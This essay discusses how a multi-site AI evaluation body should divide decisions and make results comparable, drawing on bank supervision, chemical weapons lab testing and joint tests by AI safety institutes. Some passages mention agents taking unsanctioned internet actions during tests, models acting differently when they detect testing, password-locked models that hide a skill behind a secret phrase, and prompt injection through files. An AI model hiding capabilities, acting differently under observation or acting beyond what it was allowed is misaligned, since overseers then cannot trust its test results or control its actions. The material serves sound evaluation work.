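Local supervisors who lose the decision to the centre inspect less only if they disagree with the centre strongly enough. A supervisor who thinks the centre overreacts has little reason to look for problems. If the disagreement is mild, supervisors inspect more. The centre's tougher standard is expensive to meet, so fewer banks meet it, which leaves more risky banks to catch. Central control then makes the banking system safer, but under strong disagreement it can make the system riskier despite the tougher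 standard.

The gloomy case seems more worrying for AI evaluators than for bank supervisors. AI developers may respond to a tougher standard much as banks do, but a lazy inspection of an AI system is harder to spot, since a low score may just mean the system is weak. A site that expects headquarters to overreact to every alarming result could quietly try fewer prompts without recording anything false.

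### Bank examiners who take turns

American bank examinations offer unusually good evidence on how much inspectors with different employers disagree. A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two supervisors have taken turns examining many of these banks, with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks, and the bank can't choose which supervisor comes next.

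*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how state and federal examiners rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Examiners score each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. Since the rotation schedule doesn't depend on a bank's health, a systematic gap between state and federal scores should come from the examiners rather than the banks.

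Federal examiners were tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a score of 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed this by making 55% of the upgrades. Most visits left the rating unchanged, but a switch from a state to a federal examiner worsened the score by about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's own ratings. The gap was largest for management, the part of the score that depends most on the examiner's judgement.

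The evidence suggests that the state examiners were too lenient rather than that the federal ones were too harsh, though this is harder to establish. States whose examiners were most lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures. For individual banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between federal and state ratings was associated with a 40% higher chance of serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues admit that this doesn't prove leniency caused the trouble, and that the ideal number of troubled banks isn't zero, since some risk-taking is useful.

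State examiners seemed to go easier on banks when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment explained more of their leniency than any other factor. States with less money and fewer trained staff were also more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks.

An evaluation site could have the same problems without anyone behaving corruptly. Its host government may want AI companies to build offices and data centres nearby. Or the site may lack skilled people, in which case it will miss things and look lenient. Headquarters should respond to a skill shortage by sending help, because taking away the site's decisions would leave the same people running the same tests.

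The rotation itself also had a drawback. Before it began, state-chartered banks faced state and federal supervision at the same time. Once the supervisors took turns, these banks received better ratings than comparable banks outside the scheme and held slightly less capital. Some banks also seemed to tidy up their accounts in the six months before a federal examination. If an evaluation body's sites took turns evaluating a developer's releases, the developer might hold back the release most likely to raise concerns until the most lenient site's turn.

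### Offices that answer to headquarters

State bank supervisors don't work for the federal government, which can't appoint or dismiss them, so the rotation study is better evidence about a federation than about branch offices. A 2015 Chinese reform is closer to the branch-office case.

China's banking regulator had its head office in Beijing and local offices in more than 300 areas. Usually a local office investigated and recommended a penalty, and Beijing decided. In January 2015 the regulator gave the local offices the final say over local banks but left national banks under the old system. Beijing still appointed the heads of the local offices and set their objectives. *Subordinates in Charge* (Dessein, Gong and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,429 branches of local and national banks over ten years around the reform.

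The chance that a local bank's branch would face a formal penalty rose by 6.3 to 8.8 percentage points relative to branches of national banks, an increase of 57% to 80% on the usual rate. The average fine fell, and fines became more varied.

Dessein and colleagues explain this by supposing that the local office is slightly biased against penalties. When Beijing decides, the office keeps quiet about borderline cases because it thinks Beijing would punish them too readily. When the office decides, it can impose small fines in some of those cases. Average fines should have gone up if the reform had made supervisors stricter or if local banks had started misbehaving more, but they did not. The effect was also larger farther from Beijing, where the head office presumably knew least.

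The study counts penalties, not misconduct, so it can't show directly that the extra penalties were deserved. But the pattern of fines makes the explanation fairly convincing, and branches of local banks also became more cautious in their lending.

Closing local offices seems to have done harm in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises nationally chartered banks, has its headquarters in Washington and over 60 field offices, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017). *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after the agency closed some field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks at the same time and place.

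Together, these studies suggest that it is safer to delegate decisions to an office whose head answers to headquarters than to an independent institution with its own loyalties. A body with both kinds of site could reasonably let its San Francisco branch settle questions on which it would want to review a foreign partner institute's decision.

### Two ways to combine a centre with local offices

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Board has formal authority over supervision, while the Reserve Banks examine the banks in their districts. Carletti and colleagues mention weekly meetings where Board and Reserve Bank staff who supervise large institutions share what they have learned.

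The Federal Reserve moved some of this authority to the centre after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 it set up the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, made up of officials from the Board and several Reserve Banks, to oversee supervision of the largest and most complex firms. The committee set priorities for these firms and compared them with each other, while Reserve Bank staff still did most of the day-to-day examining. This fits the worked example quite well, because c is larger for the biggest banks. Inconsistent supervision of those banks can hurt the whole country, while the failure of a small bank is mostly a local problem.

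The European Central Bank (ECB) instead mixes central and national staff. Since 2014 it has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area, which numbered 128 and held 85% of bank assets, according to Carletti and colleagues. Each bank has a joint supervisory team of staff from the ECB and from the national supervisors of the countries where the bank operates. An ECB coordinator, usually from a different country than the bank, leads the team. The team does the daily supervision and prepares decisions, which the ECB's governing bodies then make.

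A mixed team avoids part of the communication problem. If people from headquarters attend the inspection, the local supervisors can't as easily leave borderline cases out of their report. But the national members still have careers at home, and may have to choose between their coordinator and the boss who decides their next promotion.

National supervisors oversee the smaller banks, but the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them. Carletti and colleagues think this threat keeps national supervisors in line. Their view is in slight tension with Dessein's finding that a veto usually does more harm than good. Perhaps the difference is how often headquarters interferes. If headquarters reviews every choice, a site will tailor its proposals to what headquarters will accept. A power that headquarters uses once every few years is less likely to have that effect.

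Headquarters can also decide case by case who should do the detailed work. Colliard (2013), in *Monitoring the Supervisors*, considers a central supervisor that first gathers information about a bank, for example from a stress test, then sends in either a local or a central team. Local teams are cheaper, but they ignore harm that spreads to other countries. An evaluation body could use automated tests in the same way, letting one site continue alone if the results looked routine and sending people from headquarters to join it if they looked alarming.

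### Why AI testing is different

These lessons need some adjusting, because testing an AI system isn't much like examining a bank.

Local knowledge matters less for standard AI tests than it does for bank supervision. A bank in Ohio differs from a bank in Texas, and a local examiner may know things about either one that nobody in Washington does. Copies of an AI system, however, should behave much the same in London and San Francisco if the evaluators use the same settings. Local knowledge matters more for tests in particular languages, for work with classified information, and for judging what a developer's engineers mean when they describe a safeguard.

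Bank supervisors also eventually learn whether they were too soft. Agarwal and colleagues could check ratings against later bank failures. No comparable record exists for dangerous AI capabilities, so headquarters can't easily measure how biased a site is. It has to rely on indirect checks, such as reading transcripts or having another site repeat a test.

A bank also can't respond to an examination that went badly by refusing the next one. Most AI evaluation bodies depend on developers' goodwill for access, which gives everyone who works there a reason to be lenient. Headquarters may have more reason than the sites, since it negotiates access for the whole body and deals with ministers. The worked example assumes headquarters wants the right answer and only the sites are biased. If headquarters is the one under pressure, moving decisions to it makes the findings worse.

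Finally, security is a much bigger part of AI testing than of bank examination, because a careless AI test can hurt people outside the building.

### Who should decide what

Nobody has measured the bias, local knowledge or harm from inconsistency at an AI evaluation body, so the theory can't give exact answers, but it does provide three questions to ask about each decision. The division below is a judgement based on those questions.

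| Decision | Headquarters | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Containment and security | Sets minimum rules and approves exceptions | Add stricter rules and stop any test at once |
| Test methods | Fixes a core set of tests and their settings | Add tests and decide how to follow up surprises |
| Risk priorities | Makes sure that some site covers each major risk | Propose priorities and choose part of their own work |
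| Hiring | Appoints site heads and sets rules on conflicts of interest | Choose everyone else |
| Developer contacts | Negotiates access and names one lead per developer | Handle technical talks during a test |
| Publication | Publishes the body's report, with a deadline | Sign their own findings and add dissents |

The case for central rules is clearest for **containment and security**. In August 2026, AISI reported that its agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet during its own tests, which is a good reason for every site to follow common containment rules. A site in a hurry has a reason to cut corners, and a leak or an escape at one site harms the whole body, because developers may stop sharing their systems with any of its sites.

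Headquarters' rules should be a minimum. A stricter site may work more slowly, but it doesn't endanger the others. Anyone running a test should be able to stop it without asking permission, since the people in the room will notice trouble first. Restarting it can wait for headquarters. Headquarters should also be able to veto exceptions to the rules. Dessein is right to be wary of vetoes in general, but one bad exception could do far more harm than a few delayed tests.

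Headquarters should set the tests that the body uses to compare results, including details such as how much compute an agent may use. AISI's research on compute budgets showed that a difference in settings can be mistaken for a difference between AI systems. Specialists at the sites should help write these tests and finish them before a system arrives, as AISI's teams do.

Sites should be free to run their own tests beyond that core. If an evaluator in Nairobi notices that a system becomes oddly helpful when asked about phishing in Kiswahili, she should be able to investigate that afternoon, since her extra test doesn't make the core results less comparable. Headquarters should ask for full transcripts of both kinds of test, because a site that reports only "concern" or "no concern" can hide its borderline cases, as the local offices can in Dessein and colleagues' model.

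**Risk priorities.** The body wants its sites to work on different risks, unlike in the worked example, where differences between sites are a disadvantage. If every site works on cyber attacks because that is where the exciting results are, nobody will test for biological weapons, even though each site's choice might be sensible on its own.

Headquarters can see the gap and should be responsible for filling it, but it doesn't need to choose every project. The sites could propose how to divide the work among themselves, as Sloan's engineers might have, and headquarters could step in only if no site chose to work on a major risk. It would also make sense to let each site spend perhaps a fifth of its time, though that share is a guess, on risks that headquarters hasn't asked about. Headquarters will sometimes be wrong about which risks matter, and this work would give the sites a chance to discover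 that.

Sites should hire their own staff, within a budget and common rules on security checks and financial interests. They know their local job markets, and it does little harm if one site prefers mathematicians and another prefers former hackers. A site that had to send every candidate to headquarters would lose some to companies that can make an offer within days.

Headquarters should appoint site heads itself where it can, because they influence everything else a site does. In China, Beijing had appointed the leaders of the local offices that gained power. That probably helped to keep their goals close to the centre's, and delegation works best when goals are close.

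Headquarters often can't choose who runs a site. A foreign institute, for instance, won't let another country appoint its director. Headquarters could instead provide money, computing time or access to an unreleased system only if the site follows the containment rules and hands over transcripts.

**Developer contacts.** If each site negotiates for itself, a developer can shop around, as banks have done with regulators. Agarwal and colleagues recount how Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, moved to a different regulator in 2007 by changing its legal status, while its existing regulators were looking harder at its property appraisals and some of its riskier mortgages. An AI developer could offer its next system to the friendliest site without changing its legal status.

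Headquarters should sign the access agreements and decide which site tests what. One person should lead the relationship with each developer. That person will hear things that are never written down, so they should probably work near the developer, though they may then become too friendly with it. To reduce that risk, the lead could come from a site with no local interest in the company and could change every few years. The ECB similarly tends to choose coordinators from a different country than the bank they supervise.

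During a test, the evaluators should talk to the developer's engineers directly. Sending technical questions through headquarters would waste time and garble some of the answers.

**Publication** is the hardest of the six decisions to assign. Someone has to speak for the body, or a developer will quote whichever site's findings were most favorable. It is also dangerous if nobody can settle a disagreement between sites. Washington Mutual, a bank with about $300 billion in assets, collapsed in 2008. Agarwal and colleagues report that a congressional investigation blamed much of the failure on delayed action by two regulators whose oversight was inconsistent.

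If headquarters can rewrite findings, it can also suppress them, and it may be the part of the body that ministers and developers pressure most. It would be better for headquarters to publish the report and for the people who ran the tests to sign their own findings. Headquarters could remove details that would help an attacker, or delay a finding for a fixed period while the developer repairs a flaw, but it shouldn't be able to change a conclusion.

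In the earlier example, two New York scientists disagree about whether an AI system gives useful help with making a pathogen. Headquarters should be able to order another test and set a date for it. If the scientists still disagree when that date comes, the report should give both results and explain what each scientist did. Averaging the results into a mild warning would teach both scientists to overstate their case next time, for the reason Alonso and colleagues describe. It would also hide the most useful fact for a reader, that one way of prompting the system worked and another didn't.

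## How can several sites produce results that can be compared and trusted?

Two competent sites can test the same AI model and get different results, for example because they worded their questions differently or one let the model write for longer. Headquarters has to rule out explanations like these before it concludes that a disagreement is due to the model itself. It also has to check results that agree, because both sites can make the same mistake.

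### Three institutes test one model

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, in a trial for a new network of government evaluation bodies. The tests were old and probably too easy for the model, but the institutes mainly wanted to compare their methods.

Singapore, Britain and the United States tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and got scores of 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same eight examples. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how long it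 could reason. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The institutes disagreed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, Britain's result was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the United States' 82.7. This time the gap came from the prompts rather than a bug. The American team had spent longer on its prompt, which gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two had given basic instructions. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British score to what a casual user would get. Without knowing how the prompts differed, a reader might wrongly conclude from the scores that one of the teams was incompetent.

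### Where the differences come from

Sites that test a model with the same name may be testing different systems. A developer might give one site a version with its safeguards on and another site a version with them off. Cloud companies can also run a model with less numerical precision to save money, or limit how much text it can take in. These changes can make the model materially less capable, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

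In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of several other settings. In mid-2025, teams from Britain, the EU and Australia tested two unnamed open models, E and F, on hacking puzzles from two public collections, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They agreed on a standard set-up of ten attempts at each task and at most 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text) per attempt, then varied one setting at a time.

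| Setting | What the teams changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Added instructions on how to reason | No significant effect on success |
| Tools | Took away the Python tool or the command-line tools | Success fell slightly; without Python, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F |
| Computing budget | Doubled the token limit to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
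| Temperature (how random the model's word choices are) | Raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%; Model F changed much less |

The choice between Cybench and Intercode mattered more than any of these settings. If two sites use different collections of puzzles to measure "hacking ability", matching every other setting won't make their scores comparable.

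The small effect of the computing budget is probably specific to these models. Model E often used up its tokens, but many went to repeating plans that had already failed. The AI Security Institute's later work showed that budgets do matter for newer agents, so a limit that was generous last year could make every site underestimate this year's model by the same amount. Seah and colleagues suggest checking the limit on a comparable model before each round of testing.

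The number of attempts can also greatly change the reported result. Model E solved 49% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and for Model F the figure was 57%. Suppose a model succeeds on a tenth of its attempts at a task. A site that reports the average will report 10%. A site that gives the model ten attempts and counts any success has a 65% chance of reporting that the model can do the task. Counting any success is more relevant for a hacker who can keep trying, while the average is more relevant for a company that needs a reliable assistant.

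The more complicated the system being tested, the more ways sites can differ. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford University, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that each step from a bare model to a full system and then to several interacting agents adds sources of variation.

### Who decides what counts as safe?

A hacking puzzle has a definite answer, but someone has to judge whether an agent behaved safely. The network looked at this problem in two exercises.

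An exercise published in February 2025 compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers nine languages besides English, including Cantonese and Telugu. One AI model judged the answers.

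In the mid-2025 exercise, another group of institutes tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Seah and colleagues describe 156 tasks, which the institutes translated from English into eight languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained malicious instructions. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, and institutes with speakers of each language judged the results. Two AI judges graded the same behaviour, and the organisers kept the AI verdicts off the human judges' sheets.

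Because Singapore ran the main tests, the exercise is better evidence of differences in judgement than of whether eight institutes would have got the same behaviour out of the agents. Depending on the language, the better AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the worse one on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For instance, when an agent started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question, the humans marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some AI judges marked it as a pass.

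The humans sometimes disagreed with each other too, about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Even the report's own chapters give different pass rates for one model in English, with the Canadian team reporting 57% and the French team 60%.

The Canadian team also noticed that agents sometimes appeared safer in Farsi only because they were less capable. The agents often agreed to do something harmful and then failed because they couldn't use the translated tools. A site that counted only completed harmful tasks would have treated these failures as safe behavior, and its results would have looked worse as soon as the agents' Farsi improved.

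### The July 2026 best-practice document

The network's best-practice document gives outside evaluators a common procedure. Before testing, they should write down why they are running the test and exactly which ability they want to measure. They should then check that the test measures that ability, and that it is not so easy or so hard that it fails to distinguish between models.

According to the network, evaluators comparing models should always grade the answers in the same way, but they don't always need to use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may be a poor way to find out what another can do. On this view, the British and American SQuAD2.0 scores could both be legitimate, as long as each team explained what it was trying to measure.

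Allowing sites to adjust their prompts creates a temptation to keep adjusting until the score looks right. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate groups:

- two to five questions for getting a feel for the model
- 70–80% of the questions for improving the prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which evaluators shouldn't look at beforehand

This is sensible for a large test but awkward for a small one. Cybench has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score, and a single task could move it by around ten percentage points. The network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb.

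Evaluators should also run each question several times, report the uncertainty, and check a sample of any AI judge's grades against human grades. They should keep full logs and record the model version, the company that served the model, the exact code version, and all settings. These records give a second site a good chance of finding out why its own result differs.

To catch a badly configured model, the network suggests checking that early results roughly match the developer's own scores or other published ones, and investigating large gaps. This could make results agree for the wrong reason, because a site that looks for errors only when it disagrees with the developer will miss errors in the developer's favour. Headquarters could reduce this bias by having someone check the logs of some results that did match.

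The document also leaves out most of a frontier evaluation body's work. It covers automated tests that somebody else has already written, but not red-teaming, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps novices, or how to interpret results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will turn to agents next.

### What shared software settles

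Inspect is AISI's software for running evaluations, and Singapore has a similar package called Moonshot. Both provide standard code for sending questions to a model, handling errors and recording what happened, and both include many public tests. Two sites that use Inspect can exchange tests and read each other's logs without converting them first. Neither site has to write its own version of the standard code, which is where many bugs occur. In the hacking exercise, AISI suggested code that converted each model's messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard format.

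Using the same software doesn't standardize the prompt, the token limit, the number of attempts or the grading rules. It also doesn't show whether a test is any good or whether anyone has read the logs. Two sites could both run "the same test in Inspect" and repeat the SQuAD2.0 disagreement. To standardize those settings, headquarters has to send out a complete configuration as well as the name of the test.

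Sharing a complete configuration would still copy any fault in the test to every site. One Intercode task told the agent to look for a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues attribute four failures in ten attempts to this error. If five sites had run the task, they would all have understated the model's ability, and their agreement would have made the result seem more reliable than it was.

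### How chemical weapons laboratories are checked

None of these measures shows whether a site would notice a real danger. Laboratories that look for chemical weapons can be tested directly by sending them a sample whose contents the sender already knows.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. When its inspectors collect a sample that needs outside analysis, the OPCW can send it to a network of designated laboratories, most of them military or other government institutions. Any laboratory in a member country can apply, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. Beginners usually start with an easier competency test, and the OPCW can pair them with an experienced laboratory for training.

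To analyse environmental samples such as soil or water for the OPCW, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and a good record in the OPCW's proficiency tests. In these tests, laboratories have to identify any relevant chemicals in the samples without a short list to choose from. One institution prepares the samples and another marks the answers. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* describes a test in which laboratories had 15 days to analyse six samples.

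A laboratory's last three grades must be three As, or two As and a B, and it normally has to take at least one test a year. If it falls short, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. The rule for biomedical samples, such as blood, seems to be stricter. An Australian laboratory's team leader told Defence Connect that a designated laboratory loses its status after a single failure (*DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons*).

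The OPCW enforces these rules. In March 2026 it had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples and had suspended four, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). In the published grades, exactly four laboratories are below the pass mark, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, so these are presumably the suspended ones. The Japanese laboratory's last three grades were C, C and B. By the normal rule it would need two As to get back above the pass mark, which would take about a year at two tests a year.

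The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample sent off-site for analysis, even if their grades are perfect. The OPCW also keeps secret which laboratories worked on a case, which makes it harder for a government to pressure them. An AI evaluation body couldn't easily copy this secrecy, because a developer that provides an unreleased model usually knows who is testing it.

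A laboratory could do well on the proficiency tests and still struggle with a real case, because the tests present samples differently. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a report connected with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that the test samples came in pairs, with a label showing which one was the blank. Real samples come in sets of three unlabelled containers: the sample, a control and a blank. An AI model may similarly behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

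### A known sample for AI

The closest equivalent for AI would be a model with a planted capability. An organiser could teach an open model a harmless new skill, such as breaking an invented cipher, and then train it to act as if it lacked the skill unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. Researchers call such a model "password-locked".

Each site would receive several models, some with a hidden skill and some without. The models without one are needed, like the chemists' blanks, because otherwise a site could get full marks by reporting a hidden skill every time. Every site would get the same number of days and the same computing budget, and people who hadn't made the models would mark the answers. A harmless skill is better than a real hacking technique because a leak would do no damage.

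The main objection is that a planted skill may not be much like a natural one. A nerve agent in a test tube is the same substance as one on a battlefield, but a skill that someone recently added to a model and deliberately locked could be much easier or much harder to find than one the model picked up during its original training. A pass would show only that a site can find skills hidden in that particular way, and the organiser would have to keep inventing new ways to hide them as the sites learned the old ones.

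Measuring a site's error rate would also take many samples. Ten are enough to identify a very poor site, but not to rank two decent ones. If a site found eight of ten planted skills, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Cheaper checks can catch other problems. Every site could retest the same downloaded model every few months, which would reveal whether a site's software or habits had changed relative to the other sites. Or headquarters could send out old transcripts in which it knows a model cheated, and see who notices.

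The organiser would have to keep its samples secret. In July 2026 NIST, the US measurement agency, launched a programme that tests AI models on data that nobody can use for training, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. That programme tests models rather than evaluators, but it needs the same kind of secure storage.

Planted skills also can't show what a model will do outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Several sites could all have this problem even if their records were excellent.

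### When should two sites test the same model?

Suppose a site misses a real danger with probability 0.2 and raises a false alarm about a harmless model with probability 0.1. These numbers are invented, though proficiency tests might eventually supply real ones. Would a second site with the same error rates help?

The answer depends on how the body combines the two results. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations in which any one of several people can approve a project with organisations in which everyone must approve it. The first kind accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

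With AI evaluations, the equivalent choice is whether one site's alarm is enough. The figures here assume that the two sites' errors are independent. If one alarm is enough, the body misses a danger only when both sites miss it, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But either site can raise a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If both sites have to agree, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01, but the body misses a danger whenever either site does, which happens with probability 0.36.

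In practice, the sites' errors are unlikely to be independent. If both sites use the same prompts, both will miss any skill those prompts don't bring out. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a danger is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
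| One site tests | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Either site's alarm counts | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.145 |
| Both sites must agree | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.055 |

Under the either-site rule, adding a second site whose errors are independent of the first site's cuts the miss rate by 0.16. If the two sites' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is half as large. If the correlation were 1, the second site would add cost without reducing the miss rate.

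Whether a second test is worth paying for also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and missing a danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With one site, the expected harm per model equals 1.09 false alarms. Under the either-site rule, an independent second site reduces this to 0.37, while a correlated one reduces it only to 0.73. If a second test costs as much as half a false alarm, it is worth buying only from the independent site.

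Now suppose only one model in a hundred is dangerous, as might be true of minor updates. Expected harm is 0.20 with one site and 0.21 with two under the either-site rule, because the extra false alarms do more harm than the second site prevents by catching more dangerous models. A body should therefore save its second tests for models that might be a big step up in capability, and for risks where a miss would be disastrous.

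The either-site rule is more tolerable if an alarm leads to an investigation rather than a blocked release. In the example with one dangerous model in ten, two independent sites would disagree about 19% of the time. If the body investigated every disagreement and always reached the right answer, it would miss only 4% of dangerous models and wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones. Investigations won't always succeed, but the three institutes that compared their GSM8K logs did find the cause.

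For this to work, each site has to record its conclusion before it sees the other's. The sites should also differ in such things as their prompts, tools and staff backgrounds. They can still share a core set of tests for comparing models, but the tests that a second site designs itself are the most likely to catch a danger that the first site missed.

*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that institutes could instead reduce duplication by recognising each other's evaluations. That seems right for minor updates, but for a major release it would leave every country exposed to one institute's mistakes. The article also warns that institutes could come to rely too heavily on partners who might stop cooperating after a political dispute.

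*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, leans toward the opposite view. It calls for developers to host several evaluation organisations across the main risk areas and to encourage those organisations to share how their conclusions differ. By the arithmetic above, this would help most if at least two of the organisations covered the same risk with different methods.

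### Two laboratories for nuclear weapons

The United States has funded this kind of duplication for more than 70 years. The Los Alamos laboratory designed the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and his allies thought Los Alamos needed competition. Each laboratory is responsible for particular types of warhead, and scientists from the other review its work.

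Peer review became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons by exploding them. Scientists who disagree about whether an ageing warhead still works now have to rely on simulations, experiments on parts of the weapon, and records of old tests. Outside reviewers who have designed weapons and have their own computer models are well placed to spot a bad assumption. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because they can't ethically give a model to terrorists to test whether it helps them.

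The two laboratories aren't fully independent, because they use much of the same test data and answer to the same government agency. They have also competed for work, which gives reviewers a reason to look hard for faults but may tempt them to exaggerate what they find.

The duplication is expensive because the country maintains two groups of weapons designers, two sets of supercomputers and two highly secure sites, and each laboratory costs billions of dollars a year. The expense is easier to justify because the laboratories also do other research and because an undetected fault in a nuclear warhead could be catastrophic.

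An AI evaluation body couldn't afford two full teams for every risk, and there may not be enough specialists to staff them. It could instead keep a second team for only one or two of the worst risks, such as biological weapons, at a site that builds its own tests. Between major releases, that team could review the first team's transcripts and make the planted models for everyone else's proficiency tests.

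## Should the body be public, private or a mixture?

The US government owns the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories, but private contractors employ the scientists. An AI evaluation body could also be split between government and private organizations, because employing evaluators, deciding who qualifies as one and overruling their findings are separate powers. People who argue for a "public" or "private" body usually have a particular division of these powers in mind.

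### The case for public testing

Governments know things about weapons that they can't share with most private evaluators. If a model produces detailed instructions for building a nuclear device, the people best able to judge whether they would work have security clearances and know real designs. An evaluator without this knowledge could miss a dangerous answer or raise the alarm over a useless one. Intelligence agencies also have some idea of who is trying to get such weapons and what is holding them back, which helps in choosing what to test.

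Public evaluators also don't depend on developers to rehire them. If a private evaluator becomes too lenient, its customers will probably notice first, but they are the companies it tests and have little reason to complain. Legislators can question the head of a public body, and state auditors can inspect its work.

Public testing has had some practical success too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that private organisations should do most of the work, but it credits the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

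Secrecy weakens accountability, though, because legislators can't ask useful questions about tests they know almost nothing about. MLex (2026) reports criticism of the Trump administration for not publishing the details of a voluntary assessment regime that it had promised in a June executive order.

A government with no commercial tie to a developer may still want that developer to do well. Its armed forces may use the developer's models, or its ministers may hope the developer will beat foreign competitors.

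### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing," in which outside experts would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

Private auditors, some of them non-profits, would do this work. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors' competence and independence, accredit or supervise them, and punish negligent or misleading audits. Governments would get help with supervision from an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

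One argument for this arrangement is that most governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with new models. AISI is a partial counterexample because it has a large technical staff, but the argument seems to apply to CAISSI, which has a smaller budget and has changed directors rapidly.

Private auditors would have trouble hiring as well. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with frontier developers' staff and contractors. Many of these people move in the same social circles and think about AI risks in similar ways. Licensing ten new audit firms wouldn't produce enough new experts to staff them, at least for a few years.

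The other main argument for private auditors is that they would limit the government's power over AI companies. Governments will regulate AI and use it for national security whoever does the evaluation. If the same government also did all the testing, it would control the rules, the evidence and the penalties. Private auditors would make it harder for an administration to exaggerate a danger in a company's model to hurt the company, or to overlook one to help it.

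This argument is more durable than the one about hiring, because it is difficult to answer by giving a public body more money. But Brundage and colleagues' plan leaves the government with a good deal of influence, because auditors that displease it could lose their accreditation.

Some of the paper's nearly 50 authors work for Apollo Research, METR and other organisations that already evaluate AI models and might get more work if audits became standard. This possible conflict of interest doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong.

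### Auditing the company as well as the model

Most public evaluation bodies test models. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the company's overall risk. They call this an abstraction error.

For example, an evaluator might find that a chatbot is well protected while the company's staff use a more powerful internal version with fewer restrictions. Or the company might change the chatbot's filters a week after the test. It might guard its public product but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on a poorly secured server. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards the evaluator tested.

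This is a good argument for wider audits, but it doesn't settle who should carry them out. A public body with the right legal powers could interview a company's staff and inspect its servers too.

Because audits can vary a lot in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can rely on a result.

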